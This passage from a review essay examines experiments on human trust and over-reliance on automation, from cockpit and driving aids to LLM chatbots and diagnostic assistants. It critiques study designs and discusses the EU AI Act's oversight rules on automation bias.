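A system can also alert its operator to a possible error before the outcome is known, by displaying its confidence in each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with pilots in a simulator, using an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. They told one group only how reliable the aid was overall, and gave the other continuously updated information about its confidence. Pilots with the updates estimated the aid's accuracy better and had fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

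Pilots can use updated confidence, but not an overall figure, to judge whether to follow the advice on the screen now, so updates should improve resolution. This result is more relevant to working operators than most of the others, because the participants were pilots doing something close to their real job. But the experiment tests only one part of the feedback claim, because the display warned pilots of possible errors in advance and the experiment did not vary how they learned of errors afterwards.

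Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tried a simpler version with 41 students. A simulated radar image appeared for one second, and then an aid gave its confidence that the image contained an enemy target as 75, 50 or 25 percent. At each confidence level, that percentage of the images did contain a target. The students gave their answer and then learned whether it was correct.

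The students followed the aid's stated confidence closely. With clear images, they reported a target in an average of 18.4 of 24 cases at 75 percent confidence, 12.5 at 50 percent, and 8.2 at 25 percent. But they also raised more false alarms as confidence increased. When no target was present, they reported one 63 percent of the time at 75 percent confidence, compared with 36 percent without the aid.

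Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, but the students may not have relied on the aid too much. At 75 percent confidence, 18 of the 24 images contained a target. The students' averages imply about 3.4 missed targets and 3.8 false alarms, or roughly seven errors. Someone who ignored the images and always reported a target would have made six. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the students would have done slightly better by relying on the aid completely. A high rate of false alarms can result from using accurate information sensibly, so it doesn't by itself show overreliance.

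The description of the aid also influenced the students, although they should have ignored it. The researchers told some of them that the aid was an advanced expert system and others that it was obsolete, but it performed identically for both groups. With blurred images and 75 percent confidence, students who were told the aid was advanced reported a target in 20.3 cases out of 24, compared with 17.8 for those who were told it was obsolete. Feedback after every answer did not remove this difference.

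The usefulness of a confidence display also depends on how well the machine estimates its own accuracy. In the naval game, half the players saw a confidence score based on the probability that the advising program assigned to its chosen action. Such a score shows how strongly the program rated that action above the alternatives, which may have little to do with whether the action was good. Across the 74 studies of AI advice, Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that showing the AI's confidence produced synergy. McGuirl and Sarter's result is therefore good evidence that an informative display can help, but it does not show that adding a confidence score to just any machine will help.

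### Too much trust or too little

On this evidence, mediocre feedback causes both overreliance and underreliance, depending partly on whose errors stay hidden. Operators may rely on the machine too much when its errors are hidden, because it looks better than it is, and too little when their own are hidden. Suppose an operator is wrong in 20 percent of cases and the machine in 10 percent, but the operator learns of all the machine's errors and only 40 percent of their own. The operator then seems to be wrong in only 8 percent of cases, and mistakenly ignores the machine.

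Overreliance is the more likely result when someone supervises a machine that usually works unaided. The operator makes few decisions to compare with the machine's, and a missed alarm may leave no trace. People also seem to expect the machine to do well from the start. The students Dzindolet tested did, and the choices of the group that had seen only dice suggest the same. Without feedback, operators would keep that expectation. This is a good reason to believe the feedback claim for monitoring tasks, but these experiments support it only indirectly, because none of them hid a machine's errors from some operators and then measured how often those operators checked the machine.

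People who take advice one case at a time could rely on the machine too much or too little. They see its answer next to their own and may remember its mistakes better than theirs. Feedback that highlights every machine error but never shows users when they were wrong to overrule the machine could replace overreliance with disuse.

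## Driving simulators and test tracks: drivers told only part of what their car cannot do

Experiments in driving simulators and on test tracks give ordinary drivers a realistic task and a physical or simulated hazard, often with only seconds to react. Some also vary what drivers learn beforehand about the car's limits, so they help test whether partial training leads drivers to miss cues.

### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

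Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of such a system. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, covers this experiment and a second study on public roads.

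Seventeen drivers read a correct description of the system. Another 17 read an idealised one that left out the problems they would meet, and the remaining 17 read one that added problems that never occurred. All 51 then used the same system to drive the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. The experimenters also gave them a visual side task and recorded how often they worked on it, reasoning that a driver who expects trouble will leave it alone.

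Correctly informed drivers did less of the side task when they reached a situation that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Leaving a limitation out of the description therefore lowered drivers' attention the first time they met it. The warned-only students in Berlin similarly caught up after their first missed alarm.

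Unlike the Berlin students, these drivers could recognise the risky situations and save their attention for them. They had also learned to do this from a description, without practising any failures.

The trust ratings fit less well with the simple claim that incomplete information makes drivers trust a system too much. Drivers given the idealised description had higher trust only at the start. Their trust then fell from drive to drive and did not recover, while trust among the correctly informed drivers grew steadily, although both groups met the same problems. Incomplete information can therefore cause too much trust before the first failure and perhaps too little afterwards. Manufacturers that hide a system's limits to win customers' trust may keep that trust only briefly.

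Drivers who had read about non-existent problems trusted the system less at first, but their trust grew. The problems they never met faded from their understanding of the system, and by the second drive they were paying less attention in situations where they had expected problems. This did no harm because the problems were fictitious. But 15 new users who read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on public roads ten times over two months also tended to forget real limitations they had not met. From experience alone, a driver can't know whether a problem they haven't met is real.

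Trust and learning in the road study levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. Drivers are unlikely to encounter a rare limitation in that time. The thesis recommends reminding them of such limitations periodically, for instance on the car's display.

### Looking at an obstacle and driving into it

Drivers may also fail to act on a limitation they have recently heard about. On the AstaZero test track in Sweden, experimenters asked 106 Volvo employees to supervise a car that steered itself and followed a lead car almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle across a curve 14 seconds before they reached it, but the lead car then hid it until about three seconds before impact.

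In the first of three experiments, researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole route but that they should supervise it. The drivers got no reminders to watch the road. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked by itself. Because the car stopped in time, this experiment cannot show how many drivers would have crashed otherwise.

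In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away from the road for too long. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 had taken a half-hour class, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. The class taught them that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer to avoid them. Half of these 60 drivers also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

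| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle. The fairest comparison of the manual and the class is between the first two rows, which hardly differ. The groups were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, and no group faced the same danger without instruction. Still, about a quarter of the drivers who took the class hit the kind of obstacle it had warned them about.

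The reminders improved where drivers looked. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who received them had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. But reminders to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who got them hit the obstacle, and seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel beforehand. Drivers get feedback on their own behavior from these reminders but learn nothing about which obstacles the car will miss.

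The researchers attribute the crashes to drivers' mistaken expectations of the car. To avoid the obstacle, a driver has to see it and realise the car will not deal with it. Most of the drivers who crashed after taking the class said they realised this too late. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. Some said they trusted the car because it had driven smoothly until then.

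This is a convincing account of some of the crashes, but the drivers gave their ratings and explanations afterwards, when trust in the car was also a convenient excuse. Attention also mattered. Among drivers who took the class, six of the 16 who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, though their eyes had been on it. They may have looked without taking it in, like some of the students in the life-support task. A driver who notices an obstacle three seconds before impact doesn't have time to wait a second for the car to brake.

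Nobody drove the route manually, so we don't know how many drivers would have hit such a late-appearing obstacle without automation. Some presumably would have, so the 28 percent can't all be attributed to overreliance.

The 16 drivers who read the manual had already experienced one failure. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. The researchers suggest that experience of one kind of failure may not protect against another, or that trust may have recovered in the meantime. The drift may also have wrongly taught some drivers that the car would correct its own mistakes, because it steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds if they did nothing.

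### Trust after a visible failure

On the test track, drivers had no sign until the last moment that the car could not detect the obstacle. Drivers respond quickly when they can see a failure. In two simulator experiments at Ulm University, people played a game on a tablet while a car drove itself along a motorway, and rated their trust at intervals on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, with 31 people, trust dipped when the car asked them to take over and recovered soon afterwards.

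About half of them then experienced a malfunction. The car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the roadside, which is the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge recommended. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 but returned to 5.7 after the next overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, these people trusted the car about as much as those who had seen no malfunction. A later request to take over lowered trust in both groups. Trust had not recovered by the final rating, but that rating came too soon to show whether the drop would last.

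In the second experiment, some of the 47 participants learned in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and they also experienced an emergency stop during practice. This preparation did not measurably lower their trust before the main drive. When the malfunction occurred, their trust fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.67, while trust among participants without the preparation fell from 5.60 to 5.13.

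The difference is suggestive, but these two groups had only 12 and 11 people. The experimenters tested for a dip in each group separately, which doesn't show that one dip was larger than the other. They also combined the explanation with practice, so either could have caused the difference.

Steady trust after a malfunction isn't necessarily well calibrated. People who expected an occasional malfunction had little reason to change their minds when one occurred. But they might also have excused the fault because of the explanation, as Dzindolet's students did. The Ulm experimenters did not measure how much people watched the road, which might have helped distinguish these possibilities.

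Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured trust and monitoring during conditional automation, which lets drivers do something else as long as they take over when the car asks them to or when it fails. Forty people each completed three simulated drives of about 15 minutes and could watch YouTube on a tablet. The experimenters asked for a trust rating eight times per drive and used eye-tracking glasses to record where people looked.

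During the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by about a third, whether the swerves came early or late. Among people who experienced them early, trust began to rise within ten seconds of the second swerve and eventually recovered fully. They watched the road more when the failures began, then returned to their initial level of monitoring. According to the paper's conclusion, monitoring decreased after the failure, but its results show an increase.

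In the life-support task, by contrast, students who experienced one early failure checked more for the rest of the session, even as their trust recovered. The difference may be because the students could discover a wrong diagnosis only by checking, while drivers could expect to notice a swerve when it happened. The drivers also had permission to watch videos, so returning to the videos was not necessarily complacent. Whether it was safe would depend on how much time they would have to react to another swerve.

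Ebinger and colleagues interpret the quick changes in trust as high temporal specificity, and suggest helping drivers regain trust after a temporary failure so that they keep the benefits of automation. This makes sense if the fault has gone, but the drivers' only evidence of that was a few minutes of smooth driving in a car that had left its lane twice on a 33-kilometre trip. With a real car, the sensible response would be to stop using the automation and have it inspected.

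The earlier drives show that people also respond to signs of trouble before a serious failure. The first drive was sunny and uneventful, while the second had heavy rain, poor visibility, four slight swerves within the lane and the threat of losing part of the payment for poor driving. From the first drive to the second, average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8, the average number of takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time people spent looking at the tablet fell from 42 to 27 percent. Because the experimenters changed all these conditions at once, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the visible swerves. Everyone also did the drives in the same order, although growing familiarity would probably have increased trust on the second drive.

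### Telling drivers and letting them practise

Other researchers have found larger benefits from driver instruction than the test-track results suggest. In *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety describes a simulator study of 78 drivers in which a modest amount of information about what adaptive cruise control does, and where it stops working, produced large differences in their understanding and then in their performance. The foundation also studied 39 recent buyers of cars with this system in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*. Limitations were often the part these drivers understood less well, so the foundation advises trainers to concentrate on them.

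Drivers also learn by encountering a system's limits. For *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, the foundation had people drive with adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions. One group encountered only routine situations at the edge of what the system could handle, while the other also encountered rare ones. Understanding improved in both groups, so even the routine situations seem to have taught drivers something, though this does not mean that those situations prepared them for the rare ones.

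Drivers can come to understand a system better without trusting it less. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) reports that 26 people, some of them experienced users, had a more accurate understanding of the system after dealing with its failure in a simulator, but their trust in it did not change. That could be a good result if they learned where to be careful and still trusted the system elsewhere.

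In 2019, two researchers with experience of airline cockpits proposed minimum training standards for drivers. They argue that drivers need to understand the automation, their own attention, and how supervising a car differs from driving it. For example, a driver should know that mud can disable a radar sensor, that vigilance drops off after 15 to 20 minutes, and that drowsiness is a bad reason to switch the automation on. Drivers should also learn that even the car's engineers don't know all of its limits. This resembles Bainbridge's point that nobody can train operators for every fault.

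Their main evidence is the history of aviation. Safety improvements in US airlines levelled off in the late 1960s, and new warning systems brought no immediate drop in crashes. Safety improved again later, at the same time as efforts to teach pilots about automation and its effects on them. But the timing alone cannot show that training caused the improvement. Airlines also select their pilots carefully, train them far more than drivers, and usually pair them with a colleague. The two researchers acknowledge the differences in selection and training, and admit that telling drivers about the limits of their own attention has not worked well.

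The class on the test track covered several of the points on their list, including the driver's responsibility and the sensors' limits. Still, more than a quarter of the people who took it hit the obstacle. The class explained the danger and used videos, but drivers did not practise taking over when the car failed to brake for something in its lane. Such practice might help them act in time, as practice with missed alarms helped the Berlin students. An experimenter could check this by giving two groups the same class, letting only one practise avoiding a soft obstacle, and testing both a month later.

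### No real danger, and failures packed into an hour

People in a simulator cannot get hurt. Drivers on the test track were in a moving car, but they had a safety driver with them and the obstacles were soft. Some drivers who hit the bag remarked that this was a controlled test and that hitting it probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two said they had decided not to intervene. They might have braked for a solid obstacle on a public road, so the crash rate on the track may exaggerate the danger.

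Other features of these experiments could have made participants more careful than usual. Participants knew that researchers were studying them, and on the test track two members of staff were in the car. Even so, one participant fell asleep there within half an hour. The participants were also not typical drivers. Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people do, and the people in the first Ulm experiment had an average age of 24.

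The timing of failures is harder to make realistic, because experimenters can't wait for serious hazards to occur at their natural rate. The test-track drivers met an obstacle after half an hour, and Ebinger's participants experienced two serious swerves in 15 minutes. In Sweden, by comparison, there is one passenger-car crash with severe or fatal injuries for about every 39 million kilometres driven. That figure shows how rarely drivers face the most serious hazards, though it doesn't measure how often automation fails.

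Failures in quick succession may teach people to expect another, and so to watch more closely than they would on an ordinary trip. A short session also leaves out the months of uneventful driving in which trust and careless habits could grow. If half an hour of smooth driving can persuade some people that a car will avoid an obstacle, months of it could persuade more. The cruise-control experiment spread its drives over six weeks, which is better but still short compared with owning a car. Researchers can follow people for longer on public roads, where the danger is also real.

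## Experiments with AI advisers and chatbots

A driver using adaptive cruise control supervises one function and can usually see what the car is doing. Someone using a chatbot such as ChatGPT may correct a sentence, plan a trip and ask about a rash in the same window. The language model may be very good at one of these tasks and poor at another, and its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones. It also answers almost any question, so users seldom encounter a failure to respond that might prompt them to think for themselves.

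Some of this is familiar from older aids. The life-support aid, for example, had two functions, and its wrong diagnoses looked just like its right ones. Fluent language could convey more confidence than the content deserves, but its effect is less clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible reason to expect more automation bias, but the reviewers found no study that had tested it directly. An experimenter could test it by presenting the same wrong answers in polished and clumsy wording.

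AI advice can mislead people even when it is just a label rather than fluent prose. The review describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Drops that large are hard to explain unless many radiologists adopted the wrong category.

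### One assistant, three error rates

Trust in a chatbot could spread from tasks it does well to tasks it does badly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 American adults and what looked like a single AI assistant. The participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten items per task and the tasks in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30 percent of the grammar items, 60 percent of the trips and 90 percent of the picture questions.

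Participants chose whether to answer each item themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right. When they started a second task, they had used this assistant only on the first, much like an operator whose training has left out part of the job. Their first estimate on the second task therefore shows what people expect of a function they haven't practised with.

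Participants carried over part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A final estimate 10 points higher in one task went with a first estimate 3.0 points higher in the next, or 4.3 points in a simpler statistical model. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is right 85 percent of the time, and another finishes the grammar items believing it is right 40 percent of the time. Their first estimates for trip planning would differ by 13 to 19 points, although the AI plans trips equally well for both.

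Some of this could be temperament, since a person who is optimistic about AI will give high estimates in every task, even without transferring anything from one task to the next. The main model allows for such differences, but not precisely, because each person changed tasks only twice. The random order offers a cleaner check because chance decided who had just worked with a good or a bad assistant. The assistant's accuracy in the previous task predicted people's first estimates in the next one, but only when the model left out stated beliefs. Some transfer therefore seems real.

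Someone who has watched an assistant misjudge seven sentences out of ten has learned something about how well its makers built it, and has some reason to expect less of it on other tasks. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in regarding any transfer of belief between tasks as a departure from rationality, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each one. More than half of the difference in belief disappeared when the task changed, so participants treated the functions as partly separate. The result falls between the Berlin experiments, where doubts about an alarm did not measurably spread to diagnoses, and Muir and Moray's finding that distrust does spread.

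Once a task was under way, participants corrected their estimates slowly. The researchers had asked them in advance how their estimate would change if the next answer were right or wrong, and used the replies to calculate how far each person should move under Bayes' rule. On average, people moved about half that far. If the rule called for a drop from 70 to 56 after a wrong answer, a typical participant would drop only to about 63. The true shortfall may be smaller, because replies to hypothetical questions are noisy and that noise makes people look less responsive than they are. The strictest quality check left only 3,430 usable belief changes from 7,200 trials.

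Participants handed over more items to the AI when they thought it was more accurate, and fewer when they felt confident in themselves. This supports the idea that trust leads to reliance, which Wickens warned researchers not to take for granted. However, the experiment didn't test whether participants would check the AI's answers, because they chose whether to hand over an item before seeing its answer.

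Participants also learned the correct answer after every item, which chatbot users rarely do. Ten clear results per task gave them a chance to correct a mistaken first impression. Someone who moves from a task a chatbot does well to one it does poorly, and never learns which answers were wrong, might keep that impression much longer.

Participants who knew more about AI were not more cautious. Those who scored a point higher on an AI literacy questionnaire gave first estimates about 2.3 points higher. This is only a correlation, and people who find AI useful may learn more about it, but it is a reason not to assume that general education about AI makes people sceptical.

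### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, but for the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

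According to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for sensible next steps. They gave the most points for choosing the best leading diagnosis.

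| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the reasoning scores of the doctors given flawed advice averaged about 28 points lower on the other three. The gap was probably larger among those who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

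Qazi and colleagues conclude that the flawed advice induced automation bias. The scores alone don't establish this, because the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared AI-trained doctors with and without access to a language model. Among the 58 who completed it, those with access scored 71.4 percent and those without scored 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. A doctor who spotted a planted error, ignored the advice and worked unaided might therefore also lose about 28 points on that case.

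The two trials had different participants, so the close match may be a coincidence. Many of the doctors probably followed the bad advice, as people did in most of the experiments described so far. But to measure how many were misled, the researchers would have needed a third group working on the same cases without ChatGPT. Manzey and colleagues included such a group in their life-support experiment.

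The trial also doesn't measure the effect of the training, because everyone had taken the course. Trained doctors did worse with flawed advice, but the training may still have helped them. If the course didn't include practice with the kind of wrong diagnoses the doctors later met, the Berlin results suggest it would have given them only limited protection.

Doctors who used the language model in the earlier trial seem to have relied on it too little. Working alone, the model outscored them by 11.5 points, so on average they would have done better to adopt its answers. In the other trial, doctors with similar training did worse when the advice was bad. A course that made doctors more suspicious in general could reduce the harm from bad advice but lead them to ignore more good advice.

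In 2026 the research group tried giving doctors information about individual answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

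The improvement agrees with McGuirl and Sarter's result for pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence. A doctor can use a red light on one case without doubting the other five. But the researchers added the benchmark figure and the traffic lights together, so we don't know which helped. The doctors may also have been following the lights instead of thinking harder about the case. Planted errors also favour this method, because other models have a good chance of detecting an error that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they might make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

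Evidence from working clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA in some consultations. If they had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a classification program did little better than chance at telling the two apart. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. The evidence is weaker than that, because when a chatbot mostly reaches the same conclusions as the doctor, the notes look the same whether or not the doctor copies it. The comparison also doesn't show what the doctors would do with a wrong assessment.

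### A plan with a step missing

The doctors could in principle see that a recommendation didn't fit the case. An omission is harder to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. In the first of two studies, 200 people could ask for a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. The researchers had removed one key step from each plan.

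The screen displayed a warning that such systems can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information. Participants also had a reason to look for gaps, because the most complete plan for each event would earn a $10 bonus. Those who asked for the advice or relied on it still did not check it thoroughly and missed key information, although their own plans were more detailed.

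This resembles the omission errors in the monitoring experiments. People may assume that a long, orderly list of steps is complete, just as they assume that a quiet alarm means they are safe. However, the people who took the advice had chosen to, and they tended to be less confident in their own planning, so they might have missed the step without it.

The second study avoids this problem for confidence because the researchers randomly chose which of its 300 participants would see advice. Those who saw it were more confident in both the AI and themselves. They rated their confidence right after submitting each plan, without first finding out how good it was. This fits the positive loop between trust and experience, in which a user counts an unexamined answer as a success. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, since a more detailed plan can be better even if it lacks a step.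 But that confidence could also make the next plan seem less in need of checking.

Chatbot warnings of this kind are common. In the study, participants often checked the chatbot's output poorly, even with a warning next to the request button and money at stake. Every participant saw the warning, so the study can't show whether it improved checking.

### Showing people where a model breaks down

A more specific warning could describe the particular model's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 people in the UK an AI tool that judges whether a mark on the skin is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. For each of 15 images, the tool displayed a melanoma score, a reliability score that showed how closely the image resembled the tool's training images, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the tool.

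Five groups of participants got different introductions to the tool. The first saw no examples, the second saw two confident predictions, the third saw two unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw one of each and also a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same. All participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the model's actual performance on the images.

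Only the demonstration reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of individual predictions. The set of 15 images a person was given explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Calibration also did not improve as people worked through the images. We would expect this from the feedback claim, because the researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses, and a layperson can learn little about a model's accuracy from 15 unexplained predictions. But the experiment can't show that feedback would have helped, because it had no second group that learned the diagnoses.

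People's calibration can also change without their getting better at picking out the bad predictions. If a demonstration of fragility makes people lower all their ratings, they will be better calibrated on images where the model does badly and worse calibrated where it does well. In neither case would they know which prediction to question, because the demonstration did not tell them how to recognise an image on which this particular model would fail. Similarly, a driver might learn that sensors are sometimes unreliable without learning that mud is one of the causes.

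Participants also struggled to distinguish between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, which is a problem for any study that treats such ratings as separate measures. No participant had to decide whether to see a doctor, so the results concern trust rather than reliance.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can try to reduce overreliance by making people look at the case first, without changing what they believe about the AI. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as a border guard does with a passport. An AI program gave a verdict of "match" or "mismatch", which was right for 92.5 percent of the pairs.

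In the first experiment, 80 people compared half the pairs of faces with the AI's verdict on screen from the start and half with the verdict shown only if they pressed a key. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it. This doesn't necessarily mean that asking made them less critical, since people probably ask mainly when they can't decide, and following a good adviser is then sensible. The second experiment used a percentage score for the similarity of the two faces, and people followed the AI less when they had to ask.

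In the third experiment, participants made their own decision first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed. They were less likely to follow it than when it appeared from the start. They became more confident in rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. None of the three changes significantly affected overall accuracy.

General resistance to advice brings so little benefit here because the AI is usually right. In 40 pairs, it is right on 37 and wrong on three. Suppose a person working alone is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. On average, they will disagree with the AI on 9.8 pairs, with the AI right on 7.4 and the person right on 2.4. Someone who always follows the AI will get 37 pairs right, and someone who never does will average 32. To beat the AI, the person has to keep their own answer mainly on the disagreements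 where they are right, and a delay doesn't help them identify those.

The person and the AI are both wrong on the remaining 0.6 pairs. Because they agree, the person sees no verdict and has no cue to look again.

Participants couldn't have worked out how much to trust the AI. The researchers told them that it could be wrong but not how often, and in the first experiment gave them no feedback on their decisions. With so little information, sticking with their own judgement was an understandable mistake. The third experiment would be worth repeating with a group that learned the AI's accuracy, or saw the right answer after each pair, to find out whether people could keep the benefit of deciding first without rejecting so much good advice.

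### Awareness as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses overreliance in its rules on human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not include a chatbot used to plan a dinner party. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to keep in mind that people may depend on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

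The requirement does not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers therefore have time to find out what kind of awareness helps.

An overseer who knows that people tend to rely too much on machines still doesn't know which output is wrong. They can check everything, which may take more time than they have, or trust everything a little less, which in the face-matching task would have meant losing more right answers than wrong ones. The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much. Skitka's briefed crews knew about this tendency and still followed many of the wrong directives. The event planners had a warning in front of them, and Qazi's doctors had spent 20 hours on a course that included critical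 evaluation.

None of the chatbot experiments compared people who knew about automation bias with people who didn't, so awareness may still prevent some errors. Skitka's comparison is consistent with awareness modestly reducing errors when the system gives wrong advice, but not when it fails to give an alert. Teaching people about the bias takes little effort and is reasonable as long as no one relies on it alone.

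Article 14 also requires more than this. Under the preceding point, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. This is closer to what has worked in experiments, where people did better with information about a particular failure or case. If a provider told a hospital which kinds of patient its tool misjudges, staff could act on that information.

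The AI Act requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the provider may have little control over how people use the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The laboratory evidence supports the point about context, since people missed more of an automated routine's failures when they had competing tasks, and the employer decides how many other tasks an overseer has.

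The same analysis discusses how hard the requirement would be to enforce. A provider can easily show that a notice appears on the screen, but not that the overseer still keeps it in mind six months later. An inspector would learn more by planting known errors among correct outputs, then counting the errors that overseers catch and the correct outputs they reject.

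## Surveys and observation of people at work and on the road

In a survey by Earl Wiener, more than half of 100 airline captains named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. This was their opinion about why accidents happen, and they may have formed it from accident reports rather than their own flights. A pilot who misses a cue and lands safely may never learn of it, so even honest captains could not say how often they check too little.

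### Measuring a tendency to be complacent

Psychologists have also surveyed people's attitudes to find out who is likely to monitor automation too little, a tendency they call complacency potential. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers built the original scale in the early 1990s. They collected 100 statements about automation, and four readers who knew the subject cut the list to 16. One is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. The researchers then analysed 139 people's answers to see which statements were correlated, and grouped them under confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

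The scale mostly measures how much people like and trust automation, but someone who trusts a cash machine can still count the notes. Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation, many set in busy conditions, and tested them on 475 online workers. The answers formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it.

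The respondents also read imaginary scenarios and said how often they would check the system. People whose attitudes favoured monitoring said they would check more often. The correlation was 0.42 in size, so attitudes accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in the answers. The workload scale did not predict the answers. The link with attitudes is only weak evidence about behaviour, because people who say that automation needs watching will also tend to say that they would watch it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that recording what people look at would be a stronger test. They also report that many studies found correlations between the older scale and outcomes such as error detection, so such questionnaires may help employers select operators. But they can't show whether poor feedback or incomplete training made anyone complacent.

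### Signallers and their automatic route setter

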